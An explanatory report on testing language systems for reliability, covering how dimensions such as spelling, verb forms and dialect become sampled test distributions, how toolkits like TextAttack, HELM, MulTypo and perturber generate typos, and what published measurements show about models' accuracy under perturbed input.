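# Turning reliability dimensions of language systems into test distributions, and isolating the one under test

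## What a reliability dimension is and why it must become a distribution

Language systems take text that people write and return an output such as a translation, an answer, a label or a grade. Developers mostly test these systems on edited, standard prose, but users misspell words, leave off verb endings, and write in a second language or in a dialect that the test data may not contain. Reliability testing checks whether a system still works for these users. Testers take real inputs, alter them in one respect at a time, and compare the results.

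Here is a message that a customer might send to a shop's automated support desk, in three versions:

- Clean: They delivered my parcel to the wrong address.
- Misspelled: They deliverd my parcel to the wrong address.
- Missing verb ending: They deliver my parcel to the wrong address.

Suppose the shop alters a thousand messages in each of these ways, and the system sorts fewer of them correctly than before. The system may be bad at spelling or grammar, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

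Recent measurements have the same problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested GPT-5.2 and three other models on clean questions, questions with typing errors, questions rewritten in a beginning learner's English, and questions with both changes. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-5.2 got 85.7% right on clean questions and 80.8% with the heaviest typing errors. With learner English it got between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on which first language the rewriting imitated. The rewriting changed word order, sentence structure and grammar together, so we can't tell from these scores how much a missing verb ending alone lowers accuracy.

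Testing one kind of alteration also doesn't show how a model handles another, and a single score for "imperfect English" would hide the difference. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 14 to 18 points with learner English and about 6 with the heaviest typing errors. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, it lost less than 1 point with learner English and 19 with typing errors.

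### Reliability and its dimensions

The idea of testing one kind of variation at a time, as used here, comes from *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021). Following the vocabulary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, the paper defines reliability as the degree to which a system performs "specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time".

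Tan and colleagues prefer "reliability" to "robustness", which the same vocabulary ties to "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A customer who writes in a dialect has not sent an invalid input. They also object to calling any text unlike the training data "noisy", and argue that using "reliability" requires testers to specify which communities the system will serve. A 2025 survey by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, still classifies typographical errors as "noisy inputs".

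The word "specified" is central to the IEEE definition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. In their view, average benchmark accuracy measures capability but does not establish reliability. They add that changing the model or the surrounding software can invalidate the evidence. A spelling test therefore supports a claim about one version of a system under the spelling conditions the testers specified.

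Tan and colleagues use "dimension" to mean an axis along which real inputs vary. Their candidates include capitalisation, accidental misspellings, verb forms, synonyms, word order, code-switching (moving between languages in one conversation), and the names and pronouns that mark a person's ethnicity or gender. To check that a candidate is precise enough, they recommend asking how the system performs when inputs vary along it. "Gender" is too vague for this, so they suggest "gender pronouns" instead.

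*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "dimension" in another sense. Its dimensions of reliability are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which are properties of a system's behaviour. From here on, "dimension" always means an axis along which the input varies, such as spelling or verb inflection.

The clean message about the parcel is a source example, which is a real input before anyone has altered it. Each altered version is a perturbed example. An average-case test estimates the system's expected performance across the perturbed examples that a dimension produces. A worst-case test looks for the most damaging perturbed example of each source example and scores the system on that.

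### From a named dimension to something a tester can sample

Tan and colleagues set these tests inside a procedure of six steps, whose initials spell DOCTOR:

1. Define the requirements: experts and people who speak for the affected users choose the dimensions, the metric and the score that counts as a pass.
2. Operationalise the dimensions: testers turn each one into a distribution from which they can draw perturbed examples.
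3. Construct the tests, preferably ones that need only the system's inputs and outputs, so that people outside the development team can build them.
4. Test the system and report its average-case and worst-case results for each dimension.
5. Observe the deployed system, with feedback from the people it affects.
6. Refine the requirements and the tests as problems come to light.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. A teacher, a linguist or a students' representative can say that a grading system should handle "grammar", and Tan and colleagues see it as an advantage that dimensions are abstract enough for such people to discuss. But a programmer can't turn "grammar" into a test without knowing which words change, what they change into, how many change in each sentence, and how often each change occurs.

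A more detailed description doesn't remove the difficulty. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of non-native English, has separate four-level scales for vocabulary, sentence construction and mechanics. A text at level 2 for mechanics "shows frequent errors in spelling, punctuation, capitalization, or paragraphing". A teacher could grade essays with that description, but two programmers could each write software that fits it, and one program's texts could be full of swapped letters while the other's are missing many commas.

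For a given source example and dimension, a test distribution specifies which perturbed examples can occur and with what probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who misspell *delivered* write *deliverd* 80% of the time, *delivired* 15% and *dekivered* 5%. On this source example, a system that fails only on *dekivered* has an average-case score of 0.95, while one that fails only on *deliverd* has a score of 0.20. Both have a worst-case score of 0, because each fails on at least one of the three misspellings.

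The average-case score depends on the percentages, so a tester who guesses them badly will get a precise score that doesn't reflect real writers. That is why Tan and colleagues want data on how people really write. For a worst-case test, they require only a list of possible perturbations. The list has to be sensible, because a single far-fetched misspelling can reduce the score to zero. A search that skips some of the possibilities may also miss the most damaging one, in which case the reported worst-case score is too high.

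### Why the usual tests don't isolate a dimension

The standard measure of a language system is held-out accuracy, which is its accuracy on data that developers set aside before training. This data contains misspellings and dialect forms in whatever proportions they occurred in the original collection. If they are rare, the system can fail on nearly all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy.

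Picking out the relevant held-out examples can still miss failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems one capability at a time. A condensed version, also titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2021), reports a check on BERT, then a widely used language model, which the researchers had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. BERT was right on 91.5% of the held-out reviews that contained a negation, but it failed on 74% of purpose-built sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The reviews presumably also contained plenty of other clues to the writer's opinion.

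Hand-written challenge sets, which are sets of examples people write to be difficult, get closer. Tan and colleagues call them the gold standard but see several obstacles. One is expense, and they cite a price of $60,000 for 96,000 question–answer pairs. People also can't reliably guess which inputs a large model will fail on, so the examples they write are unlikely to be its worst cases. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism of CheckList's largely hand-made tests. Crowdworkers also introduce several differences at once, including their own habits of phrasing. A separate set for each dimension would keep these differences apart, but the cost would multiply with every dimension and would have to be paid again as language changes.

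An adversarial attack automates the search. It alters an input to make a particular model fail, often by trying replacement words that a second language model proposes. Such attacks find bad cases, but without constraints they may change vocabulary, grammar and tone in the same sentence, so the resulting failure can't be assigned to any one of them. Some early attacks also changed the sentence's meaning and counted the new output as a success. Tan and colleagues keep the search but restrict it to perturbed examples from one dimension's distribution; the later section on sampling describes their algorithm. The attack then becomes a worst-case test of that dimension. If the system fails when verb endings vary, for example, the failure can be attributed to them because the test was designed to vary only those.

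### The expected response

To score a perturbed example, the tester has to know what a correct system would do with it. Tan and colleagues limit their method to systems with a defined task. They exclude raw language models because it is unclear what good performance would mean for such a model. Testers can evaluate a general chatbot this way once someone supplies the task and the answers, as Liu and colleagues did with MMLU.

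The vocabulary for expected responses comes from CheckList. Its simplest format, the minimum functionality test, is a small set of examples with known answers, like the sentence about the pilot. Two other formats come from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester may not know the right output for any single input but knows how two outputs should relate. For example, a shop's search page should not return more products after the customer adds a filter. An invariance test requires the output to stay the same after the perturbation. A directional expectation test requires the output to change in a stated way, or at least not to move in the wrong direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the system should not rate the tweet as more positive.

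A misspelling normally should not change a model's prediction, a requirement called invariance, but in 2020 it often did. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one character with its neighbour in pairs of questions and asked two models, BERT and RoBERTa, whether the questions were duplicates. The answer changed for 18.2% of the pairs with BERT and 12.0% with RoBERTa, although both models had scored about 91% on the ordinary benchmark. The condensed version of the paper adds a tolerance, under which an invariance test failed only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

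A model can fail an invariance test because the swap changed its answer from wrong to right, and it can pass by giving the same wrong answer to both versions. Testers don't need to know the correct answers to run invariance tests, so they can use any set of real messages. But to learn how often people get bad service, they also need to measure accuracy on the perturbed examples.

The expected response depends on the task, so the same dimension can call for opposite responses. In their essay-grading example, Tan and colleagues say that missing verb endings should affect the mark in a grammar exercise but not the mark for a history answer. Another of their examples is a system that looks for violent posts on social media. Dialect, spelling and word choice should not affect its decisions, but it should flag a slur that a group has reclaimed when outsiders use it and allow it among members of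 the group.

### Three sources of unrelated noise

Even when a test has a distribution and an expected response, the measured score can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the dimension under test. These changes are unrelated noise, which has three sources.

A perturbation can change the meaning of a message. "They deliver my parcel to the wrong address" could describe a single mistake, reported by someone who leaves off past-tense endings, or something that happens every week. If the support desk has to decide between a one-off claim and a recurring fault, the perturbed example may have a different correct answer from the original, or no clear one. In that case, the tester would be wrong to mark the system down for answering differently.

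Side effects of the edit are harder to see, because some arise inside the system. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and language models generally work on these rather than on letters. Common words are often a single token, while unusual strings are split into several. A tokeniser might keep *delivered* whole but cut the misspelled *deliverd* into *deliver* and *d*. The ungrammatical *deliver* might also be one token. The misspelled message would then differ from the ungrammatical one in number of tokens as well as kind of error, and comparing their scores wouldn't separate the two effects.

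*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random character replacement with whole-word deletion. When the share of characters replaced equaled the share of words deleted, character replacement disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much.

The last source is random variation. Many systems choose their words partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running an unchanged task several times and recording how often the outcomes agree. Sampling the perturbed examples adds more variation, though a large test averages much of it out. Tao and colleagues used over 1,000 inputs and found that drawing a new sample changed their overall result by less than 0.3% of its value.

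Liu and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves this randomness on. With the lightest typing errors, GPT-5.2's score on MMLU fell from 85.7% to 84.9%. The errors may have caused this 0.8-point drop, but checking would require rerunning the clean questions to see how much the score varies between identical runs.

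## Defining a dimension by the operations that produce it

Before testers can separate a dimension from unrelated noise, they have to decide which changes to a text belong to it. They do this by listing operations, each of which makes one kind of change. The dimension "spelling", for example, then covers only the changes those operations can make to a sentence.

### From a concern to an edit

Someone worried about gender bias has to narrow the worry at least twice before a programmer can test it. Tan and colleagues suggest going from "gender" to "gender pronouns", but that still leaves open which pronouns change and how often. Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations* documents the text-altering functions in HELM, a benchmark suite for language models, and its gender function requires these decisions. The tester selects "terms" or "pronouns", names a source gender and a target gender, and sets the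 probability of replacing each eligible word. Another setting replaces words in both directions, so that *he* becomes *she* and *she* becomes *he* in the same text.

Tan and colleagues provide a taxonomy for testers who don't yet know which dimensions to consider. Much of it sorts linguistic variation by level. Orthography, the written form of words, includes accidental misspellings, deliberate ones such as *thru*, and compounds run together, as in *couchpotato*. Morphology, the forms a word can take, includes changes of grammatical category, such as a verb's tense. Syntax includes the choice of preposition, as when some speakers stand *on line* and others *in line*. The last level, discourse and pragmatics, includes formality and switching between languages. The taxonomy also lists sensitive attributes, such as names that mark a person's religion, and malicious attacks. Tan and colleagues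 would have linguists set priorities among the linguistic entries and ethicists among the sensitive attributes.

Some of these entries are much easier to turn into a program than others. A word list is enough to turn *favor* into *favour*, but making a complaint more formal may mean rewriting every sentence in it.

### The parts of an operation

A complete operation has five parts: the sites that qualify, the edit, the parameters, a random seed, and the expected response. Software usually covers the first few. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Python library that builds an adversarial attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a search method and a "transformation". The transformation is close to what this report calls an operation.

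One TextAttack transformation imitates a typing slip by replacing one letter of a word with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. It applies to any word longer than one letter and takes the replacement from a table, which for *d* lists *w*, *e*, *r*, *f*, *c*, *x* and *s*. The tester can set parameters to protect the first or last letter of each word, and to choose between one random replacement and all possible ones.

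The random seed is a number that starts a program's random-number generator, so the same seed leads to the same choices. The TextAttack function has no seed parameter, so a tester who wants the same misspellings again has to set the seed elsewhere in the program. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collected 117 transformations from researchers around the world, using a template that includes a seed, a maximum number of outputs, the languages and tasks that the transformation suits, and descriptive keywords. Contributors also had to supply test cases showing what their code does.

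The expected response is the part that software most often leaves to the tester. The NL-Augmenter template comes closest to specifying it, with keywords such as "possible-meaning-alteration", which indicate that the right answer may change but don't give the new one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) attaches expectations to individual operations. When Moradi and Samwald changed "What does a barometer measure?" to "What do a barometer measure?", they expected the system to respond as before, unless its task depended on subject-verb agreement. When they inserted *not* into a question about which planet is called red, they expected the output to reflect the negation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) does the same for seven families of changes to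 school mathematics problems. For six, the answer should stay the same. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out what is wrong.

A parameter records the change the tester asked for, which may differ from the change made to the text. Golsefid therefore measures each perturbed example after generating it. An example generated for severity level 3 counts as level 2 if its text changed only that much. Some texts also contain nothing for an operation to change. Dhole and colleagues reported the share of sentences that each transformation changed, and one meant for generating text from tables changed only 1% of a set of short film-review sentences. The model's score on the set didn't change, which could be mistaken for evidence of reliability if the 1% weren't reported.

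### The test distribution in symbols

Let x be the source example, x′ a perturbed example and d the dimension. The test distribution P_d(x′ | x) is the probability of drawing x′ when the tester starts from x and varies d. To draw one, the program chooses an operation o, then a site s where it can apply, then a value c for anything still open, such as which letter to delete. The probability of x′ is the sum over every combination that produces it:

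P_d(x′ | x) = Σ P(o | x) · P(s | o, x) · P(c | s, o, x)

The sum is needed because different choices can lead to the same text. Take the six-word message "The letter has not arrived yet", and define a small spelling dimension with two operations. One deletes a letter from a doubled pair, and the program selects it 60% of the time. The other replaces a word with a misspelling from a list, and the program selects it the remaining 40%. The list contains *lettre* for *letter*, and *arived* and *arrivd* for *arrived*. Both operations can apply only at *letter* and *arrived*, so the message has two sites. If all choices of site and value are equally likely, there are seven routes:

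| Operation | Site | Choice | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete from a pair | letter | first t | leter | 0.15 |
| Delete from a pair | letter | second t | leter | 0.15 |
| Delete from a pair | arrived | first r | arived | 0.15 |
| Delete from a pair | arrived | second r | arived | 0.15 |
| Listed misspelling | letter | lettre | lettre | 0.20 |
| Listed misspelling | arrived | arived | arived | 0.10 |
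| Listed misspelling | arrived | arrivd | arrivd | 0.10 |

Three routes produce the version with the misspelling *arived*, so its probability is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40. The version with *leter* has probability 0.30, the one with *lettre* 0.20 and the one with *arrivd* 0.10. These figures are invented, but the way duplicates are counted affects real scores. A system that fails only on *arived* has an average-case score of 0.60 under this distribution. A tester who deleted the duplicates and weighted the four texts equally would report 0.75.

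If a message has no site where any of the operations can apply, the tester can exclude it or keep it unchanged. Keeping it gives P_d(x | x) = 1, and each such message moves the perturbed score closer to the score on clean text.

### What the definition gains and loses

A second team that has the operations, parameters and seed can produce the same perturbed examples and check the result. The claim also has a stated scope. "The system is reliable with spelling" is hard to refute, but another tester could refute "the system keeps its accuracy when one word in each message has a letter missing from a doubled pair".

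In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Length measured with a rod and length measured with light would then be two concepts and, strictly, should have two names.

A dimension defined by operations covers only the variation those operations can produce. The dialect function that Stanford CRFM documents uses a dictionary to replace individual words, by default from Standard American English to African American Vernacular English. It has no rules for word order or for how speakers form tenses. Tan and colleagues place dialect differences at several levels of their taxonomy, from spelling (*favor* and *favour*) through verb forms to vocabulary (*fries* and *chips*). A system could therefore do well on HELM's dialect test and still misread the verbs of the speakers it is supposed to represent.

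Psychologists ran into this problem with tests of traits such as anxiety. They use the term construct validity for whether a score reflects the attribute that people take it to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that this question arises whenever testers interpret a score as a measure of something they have not defined operationally. Samuel Messick later distinguished two ways a test can fall short. It can miss part of the attribute, as the word-swapping dialect test does, or its scores can be affected by something else, such as a change in the number of tokens.

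Tan and colleagues question their own method, asking whether anyone could guarantee that all the examples a program generates to represent African American English belong to that variety. They suggest human feedback or better generation methods as possible remedies.

One reply is to name the result after the operation. "Accuracy after word-for-word dialect substitution" is a valid description even if "accuracy on dialect" isn't. This keeps the tester from overclaiming, but people who asked about dialect still don't have an answer. To give them one, the tester has to add operations until they cover the dialect features that matter, and compare the generated texts with texts that speakers wrote. Bridgman's advice to use separate names is also useful, because results from different operations can disagree.

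Moradi and Samwald (2021) found that two ways of introducing spelling errors lowered BERT's score by very different amounts. On sorting questions by type, BERT scored 90.4 with clean text, 76.5 when they swapped neighbouring letters, and 58.4 when they inserted common misspellings. The two operations may not have altered the same number of words, so the gap doesn't show that common misspellings are inherently harder. Still, a single "spelling" score that averaged the two results would not describe BERT's performance under either operation.

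Headings can also cover less than they appear to. Dhole and colleagues reported that character-level changes reduced one model's performance by 31% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but that figure came from a single transformation.

### Edits that belong to two dimensions

Suppose a program turns "She walks to work" into "She walk to work". The result is the same whether the program deleted a letter to test spelling or removed the verb ending to test grammar. If both dimensions include this example and the system fails on it, the failure counts against both, so a weakness with verb endings will look partly like a weakness with spelling.

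Testers can prevent this by restricting where an operation applies. Moradi and Samwald never delete the first or last letter of a word, and they have a separate operation that exchanges singular and plural verb forms. With those rules, *walks* can become *walk* only as a grammatical change. *TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a toolkit for testing English and Chinese systems. By default, the toolkit's general typo function also skips the first and last letters, but its function for putting typos into names can change the last letter.

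Protecting the ends of words doesn't prevent every edit that changes a verb's form. Deleting an interior letter turns *meet* into *met*, and replacing *i* with its keyboard neighbour *u* turns *sing* into *sung*. The restriction also excludes some real typos, since people do miss the last letter of a word.

Under a second rule, the program discards a spelling perturbation if the result is another form of the same word. This removes *walk*, *met* and *sung*, whichever edit produced them. A grammar operation may produce only recognised forms of the word, so it can never generate *wakls*. Discarding every result that is a real word would be simpler but would lose slips such as *form* for *from*, which can have their own operation.

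Any rule that discards results also changes the distribution, because the remaining probabilities must again add up to 1. If the rule discards *walk*, which had probability 0.10 under the spelling dimension, the program divides each remaining probability by 0.90. Testers therefore need to publish any exclusion rule along with the operations.

### What counts as a typo

Toolkits don't follow Bridgman's advice about names. The following functions all imitate typing errors, and the last column gives one possible output of each for the input *walks*.

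| Function | Edit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| TextFlint, "Typos" | Swaps, deletes, inserts or replaces letters, sparing the first and last | wlaks |
| TextAttack, keyboard swap | Replaces one letter in the word with a neighbouring key | walka |
| NL-Augmenter, "Butter Fingers" | Replaces letters with nearby keys, or with themselves | walks |
| Stanford CRFM, "Typos" | Replaces letters with keys exactly one step away | wslks |
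| QSTN, "key typos" | Replaces letters with any letter, in either case | waQks |

The function in Stanford CRFM's HELM began as a copy of NL-Augmenter's Butter Fingers. The HELM developers limited it to adjacent keys, removed special characters such as commas, and stopped it from replacing a letter with itself. The last change alone makes the same setting alter more letters in HELM than in NL-Augmenter. QSTN, another Python library, has a function whose name suggests the keyboard, but it draws replacements from the whole alphabet and can put a capital letter in the middle of a word.

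The settings vary as well. By default, QSTN replaces each letter with a probability of 0.1. The instructions from GEM, the text-generation benchmark for which researchers started NL-Augmenter, set this probability to 0.2 for Butter Fingers. If every replacement changes the letter, a five-letter word stays unchanged 59% of the time at 0.1 and 33% at 0.2.

Toolkits also classify errors differently. Wang and colleagues have separate functions for typos, keyboard slips, dictionary misspellings and errors from scanned text, and file all four under morphology. Tan and colleagues file accidental misspellings under orthography and keep morphology for grammatical forms. When Wang and colleagues found that BERT did worse at recognising names after several "morphology" transformations, they suggested running a word corrector on the text before giving it to the model. A reader who took "morphology" to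 mean verb endings might choose the wrong fix.

Tran (2026) of IBM Research concludes in *perturber* that results reported under "typos" in two studies "need not describe the same edit". Tran attributes this to researchers rewriting the same perturbations for every study. How much the resulting scores differ is still unknown, because Tran evaluates the software and not the models that people test with it.

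### One operation per call

Tran's remedy is perturber, a Python library and web service with a fixed catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families. One family alters words, another alters characters, and others change the layout, pad the text with spaces or quotation marks, or paraphrase it with a language model. The catalogue also includes a "baseline" that returns the text unchanged. Each entry lists its parameters and default values, whether the seed affects it, and whether it is a natural change that a real user could make without altering the meaning. A later section describes how Tran checked the meaning.

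The tester supplies a text, the name of one perturbation, its parameters and a seed, and perturber returns the altered text. It doesn't run the model being tested or compute a score. For perturbations that don't rely on a language model, the same inputs always give the same output. Tran ran 63 of these perturbations 20 times over five seeds and found no differences. HELM also offers a ready-made mixture that lowercases the text, introduces contractions and misspellings, and changes the spacing. If a model does worse on the mixture, the tester can't tell which change caused the drop. With perturber, the tester can run each change separately.

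A single call can still introduce several kinds of error. Tran's "realistic_typos" perturbation combines keyboard slips, common misspellings, transposed letters, doubled or missing letters, vowel confusions, missing spaces, phonetic spellings and wrong capitals. This mix may resemble what people type, but testing transposed letters alone requires a narrower operation. Other errors have separate perturbations, including missing apostrophes and "confusable_words", which replaces a word with a valid but wrong one, such as *off* for *of*. In preliminary results on 1,172 school science questions, realistic typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.30 points and confusable words by 0.85.

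To combine perturbations, the tester passes the output of one call to the next, and the order can change the result. Tran's example uses one operation that capitalises each word and another that removes a space. Capitalising first turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", but removing the space first leaves only one word to capitalise, which gives "Helloworld".

In symbols, applying dimension 1 and then dimension 2 gives

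P_1,2(x′ | x) = Σ P_1(z | x) · P_2(x′ | z)

where the sum runs over every intermediate text z. The second operation looks for sites in z, not in the original message. Take "The letter has not arrived yet" again, with a grammar operation that turns *arrived* into *arrive* and the misspelling list from before, which has no entry for *arrive*. If the grammar operation runs first, only *letter* is left to misspell, and every result is "The lettre has not arrive yet". If the misspelling comes first, it lands on *arrived* half the time. The grammar operation then finds *arived* or *arrivd*, doesn't recognise either as a verb, and leaves it alone. So every perturbed example contains a grammatical error in one order, and only half of them do in the other.

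## Spelling: keyboard slips, misspellings and variant spellings

Someone who writes *deliverd* may have missed a key while typing *delivered*, or may believe that *deliverd* is correct. A writer who missed a key will probably get the word right next time, and their other errors will depend on the keyboard layout. A writer who doesn't know the spelling will repeat the mistake, and many of their other errors will be guesses from sound, such as *enuff* for *enough*.

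Other writers depart from a system's usual spelling without making a mistake. *Colour* is standard in Britain, and people who type *thru* in a text message usually mean to. Keyboard slips, misspellings and variant spellings each need their own operations. A program that simulates hitting the wrong keys will hardly ever produce *enuff*, and it won't turn American spelling into British.

### Four slips on one word

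Research on typing recognises four basic slips. On an English keyboard, they can change *parcel* like this:

| Slip | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The finger hits a neighbouring key instead of the right one | patcel |
| Insertion | The finger hits a neighbouring key as well as the right one | partcel |
| Deletion | The finger misses the key | pacel |
| Transposition | Two fingers strike in the wrong order | parcle |

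*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MulTypo, a program that makes these four slips in 12 languages, using each language's keyboard layout.

MulTypo counts only the keys immediately to the left and right as neighbours, because earlier research found that fingers slip sideways more often than up or down. For *d*, that leaves *s* and *f*, whereas the TextAttack function described earlier allows seven letters. MulTypo transposes adjacent letters only if a trained typist types them with different hands, since this slip often happens when one hand gets ahead of the other. In *parcel*, only *pa* and *el* qualify, so MulTypo can produce *parcle* but not *pracel*.

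### How MulTypo places a typo

The tester sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words. "The letter has not arrived yet" has six words, so a rate of 0.4 gives 2.4, which rounds to two typos. For each typo, the program goes through five steps:

1. It draws a word, with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length.
2. It draws a position in the word. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights in between rising evenly.
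3. It draws an operation: insertion 15.25% of the time, and replacement, deletion and transposition 28.25% each.
4. It checks the edit. If the edit is impossible, leaves the word unchanged or would undo an earlier typo, the program tries another operation on the same word.
5. It halves the weight of the word it has just altered.

In symbols, the probability of drawing word w is √|w| / Σ√|v|, where |w| is the number of letters in w and the sum runs over all the words v in the text. For the example sentence, the square roots add up to 12.02:

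| Word | Letters | Square root | First typo | Second typo, if the first was in *arrived* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The, has, not, yet (each) | 3 | 1.73 | 14.4% | 16.2% |
| letter | 6 | 2.45 | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| arrived | 7 | 2.65 | 22.0% | 12.4% |

Longer words are more likely to get typos, but weighting words by the square root of their length limits the effect. *Arrived* has more than twice as many letters as *has* but is only about one and a half times as likely to get a typo. Once *arrived* has a typo, its weight is halved, making it the least likely word in the sentence to get the second. It can still get both, so a rate of 0.4 doesn't guarantee that 40% of the words contain an error.

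MulTypo's position weights make typos more likely towards the end of a word. In *arrived*, the final *d* is the most likely place for a typo, at 22%, and the second letter is the least likely of those that can change, at 11%. MulTypo has no rule against replacing the *d* with its keyboard neighbour *s*, which produces *arrives* and so also changes the grammar.

The program does protect numbers by skipping any word that matches or contains an entry on a list of numerals and number words such as *three* and *million*. Without this protection, a slip could change a quantity in a maths problem and therefore the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues accept that it makes the typos slightly less realistic.

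They also put typos only in the material the model has to work on, such as a question or a sentence to translate, and leave the instructions clean. If the prompt includes worked examples, they add typos to those too, but not to the answers.

### The human check

To test whether MulTypo's typos looked real, Zhao and colleagues compared it with a program that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language each labelled the typos in 30 sentences as natural or unnatural. Half the sentences came from each program, with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. In English, people judged the typos natural in an average of 10.00 of MulTypo's 15 sentences and 4.79 of the other program's 15.

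Zhao and colleagues write that people judged seven languages, probably a number left over from an earlier version, but their results and participant figures cover twelve. MulTypo did significantly better than the layout-blind program in all of them except Arabic, where it scored 6.00 and the other program scored 6.60.

This is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. The instructions gave errors influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys as an example of natural typos, so participants knew to look for a feature that MulTypo has and its rival lacks. Participants also saw no real typos, so we don't know how many of those they would have called natural, or whether 10 out of 15 is close to the best possible score. In every language, they found the typos less natural as the typo rate rose, so a test at 70% mostly shows how a model handles text that few people would send.

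MulTypo also models only physical keyboards. Touchscreens lead to different slips, and autocorrect replaces some of them with other words. MulTypo doesn't cover Chinese, whose users typically type the sound of a word, then choose the characters from a list and can pick the wrong ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studies the equivalent problem in Japanese, where an input method editor (IME) converts what people type into Japanese characters.

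### What the typos did to 18 models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters each. Half were base models and half were the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The tasks were reading comprehension, knowledge questions, maths problems, translation, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

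At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. The loss also shrank with size in the OLMo family, from 9.5% to 4.3%. Size made no consistent difference in the Qwen family, where the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%.

Typos lowered maths scores sharply. The instruction-tuned Qwen models solved about 40% of the problems with clean text and about 27% at a typo rate of 70%, while the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at a rate of 40%. A 10% rate hardly affected the Qwen models when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models less sensitive to typos. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and perturbed text either.

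The losses also depended on the language. At a rate of 10%, Gemma's average score fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian, and Qwen's from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. Gemma's score in English rose from 56.4 to 57.5, presumably by chance.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Liu and colleagues found that typing errors also reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy, but they generated the errors differently, so the sizes of the losses aren't comparable.

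### Typos that ignore the keyboard

The same researchers then gave one Qwen model the typos that ignore keyboard layout, and it did worse than with MulTypo's. The difference was statistically significant at all three typo rates on maths and reading comprehension, but at none of them on knowledge questions or on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

A separate comparison tested a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters in four languages. At a typo rate of 40%, it solved 42.7% of the maths problems with MulTypo's typos and 26.0% with typos that ignored keyboard layout. At a rate of 70%, it solved 38.8% and 12.0%, respectively.

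Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in their training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also don't make clear whether the layout-blind program protected number words. If it didn't, part of the gap on maths problems comes from typos in those words.

Many earlier tests didn't account for keyboard layout, and some current tools, such as QSTN, still don't. Their results are valid for random letter changes but probably overstate the effect of human typing errors, at least for maths and reading comprehension. There is no simple correction, because the gap between the two kinds of error varies with the task and the typo rate. In the Gemma comparison, the gap on maths was 7 points at a typo rate of 10% and 27 points at 70%, while on translation there was almost no gap at 10%.

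### Lists of errors that people made

Testers can collect real errors instead of simulating them. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that researchers rarely do this because natural misspellings are hard to collect. The usual shortcut is a list that pairs correct words with misspellings people have written. A program looks up each word of the source example in the list and substitutes a misspelling if there is one.

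Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, made such lists for French, German and Czech. They took the errors from corrections in Wikipedia's edit histories and from texts by language learners. They replaced every word that had a listed error with a misspelled form, which changed between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts. They also tried four synthetic operations, including one that replaced a letter in every word with a letter from an adjacent key.

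The translation systems of the time did badly with all of them. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human's, one French system scored 42.5 with clean text, 17.4 with real errors and 8.3 with keyboard typos. The keyboard operation altered more than twice as many words, so we can't conclude from these scores that real errors are easier to handle.

Training the French system on keyboard typos did not improve its score on text with real errors. After this training, it scored 38.9 on text with keyboard typos but only 16.9 on text with real errors. After training on real errors, it scored 36.0 on them.

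Belinkov and Bisk then examined about 40 of the German errors. They attributed 34% to sound, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32% to missing letters. None of their synthetic operations produced either kind of error. However, the later paper *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a mixture of four kinds of synthetic error recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural errors.

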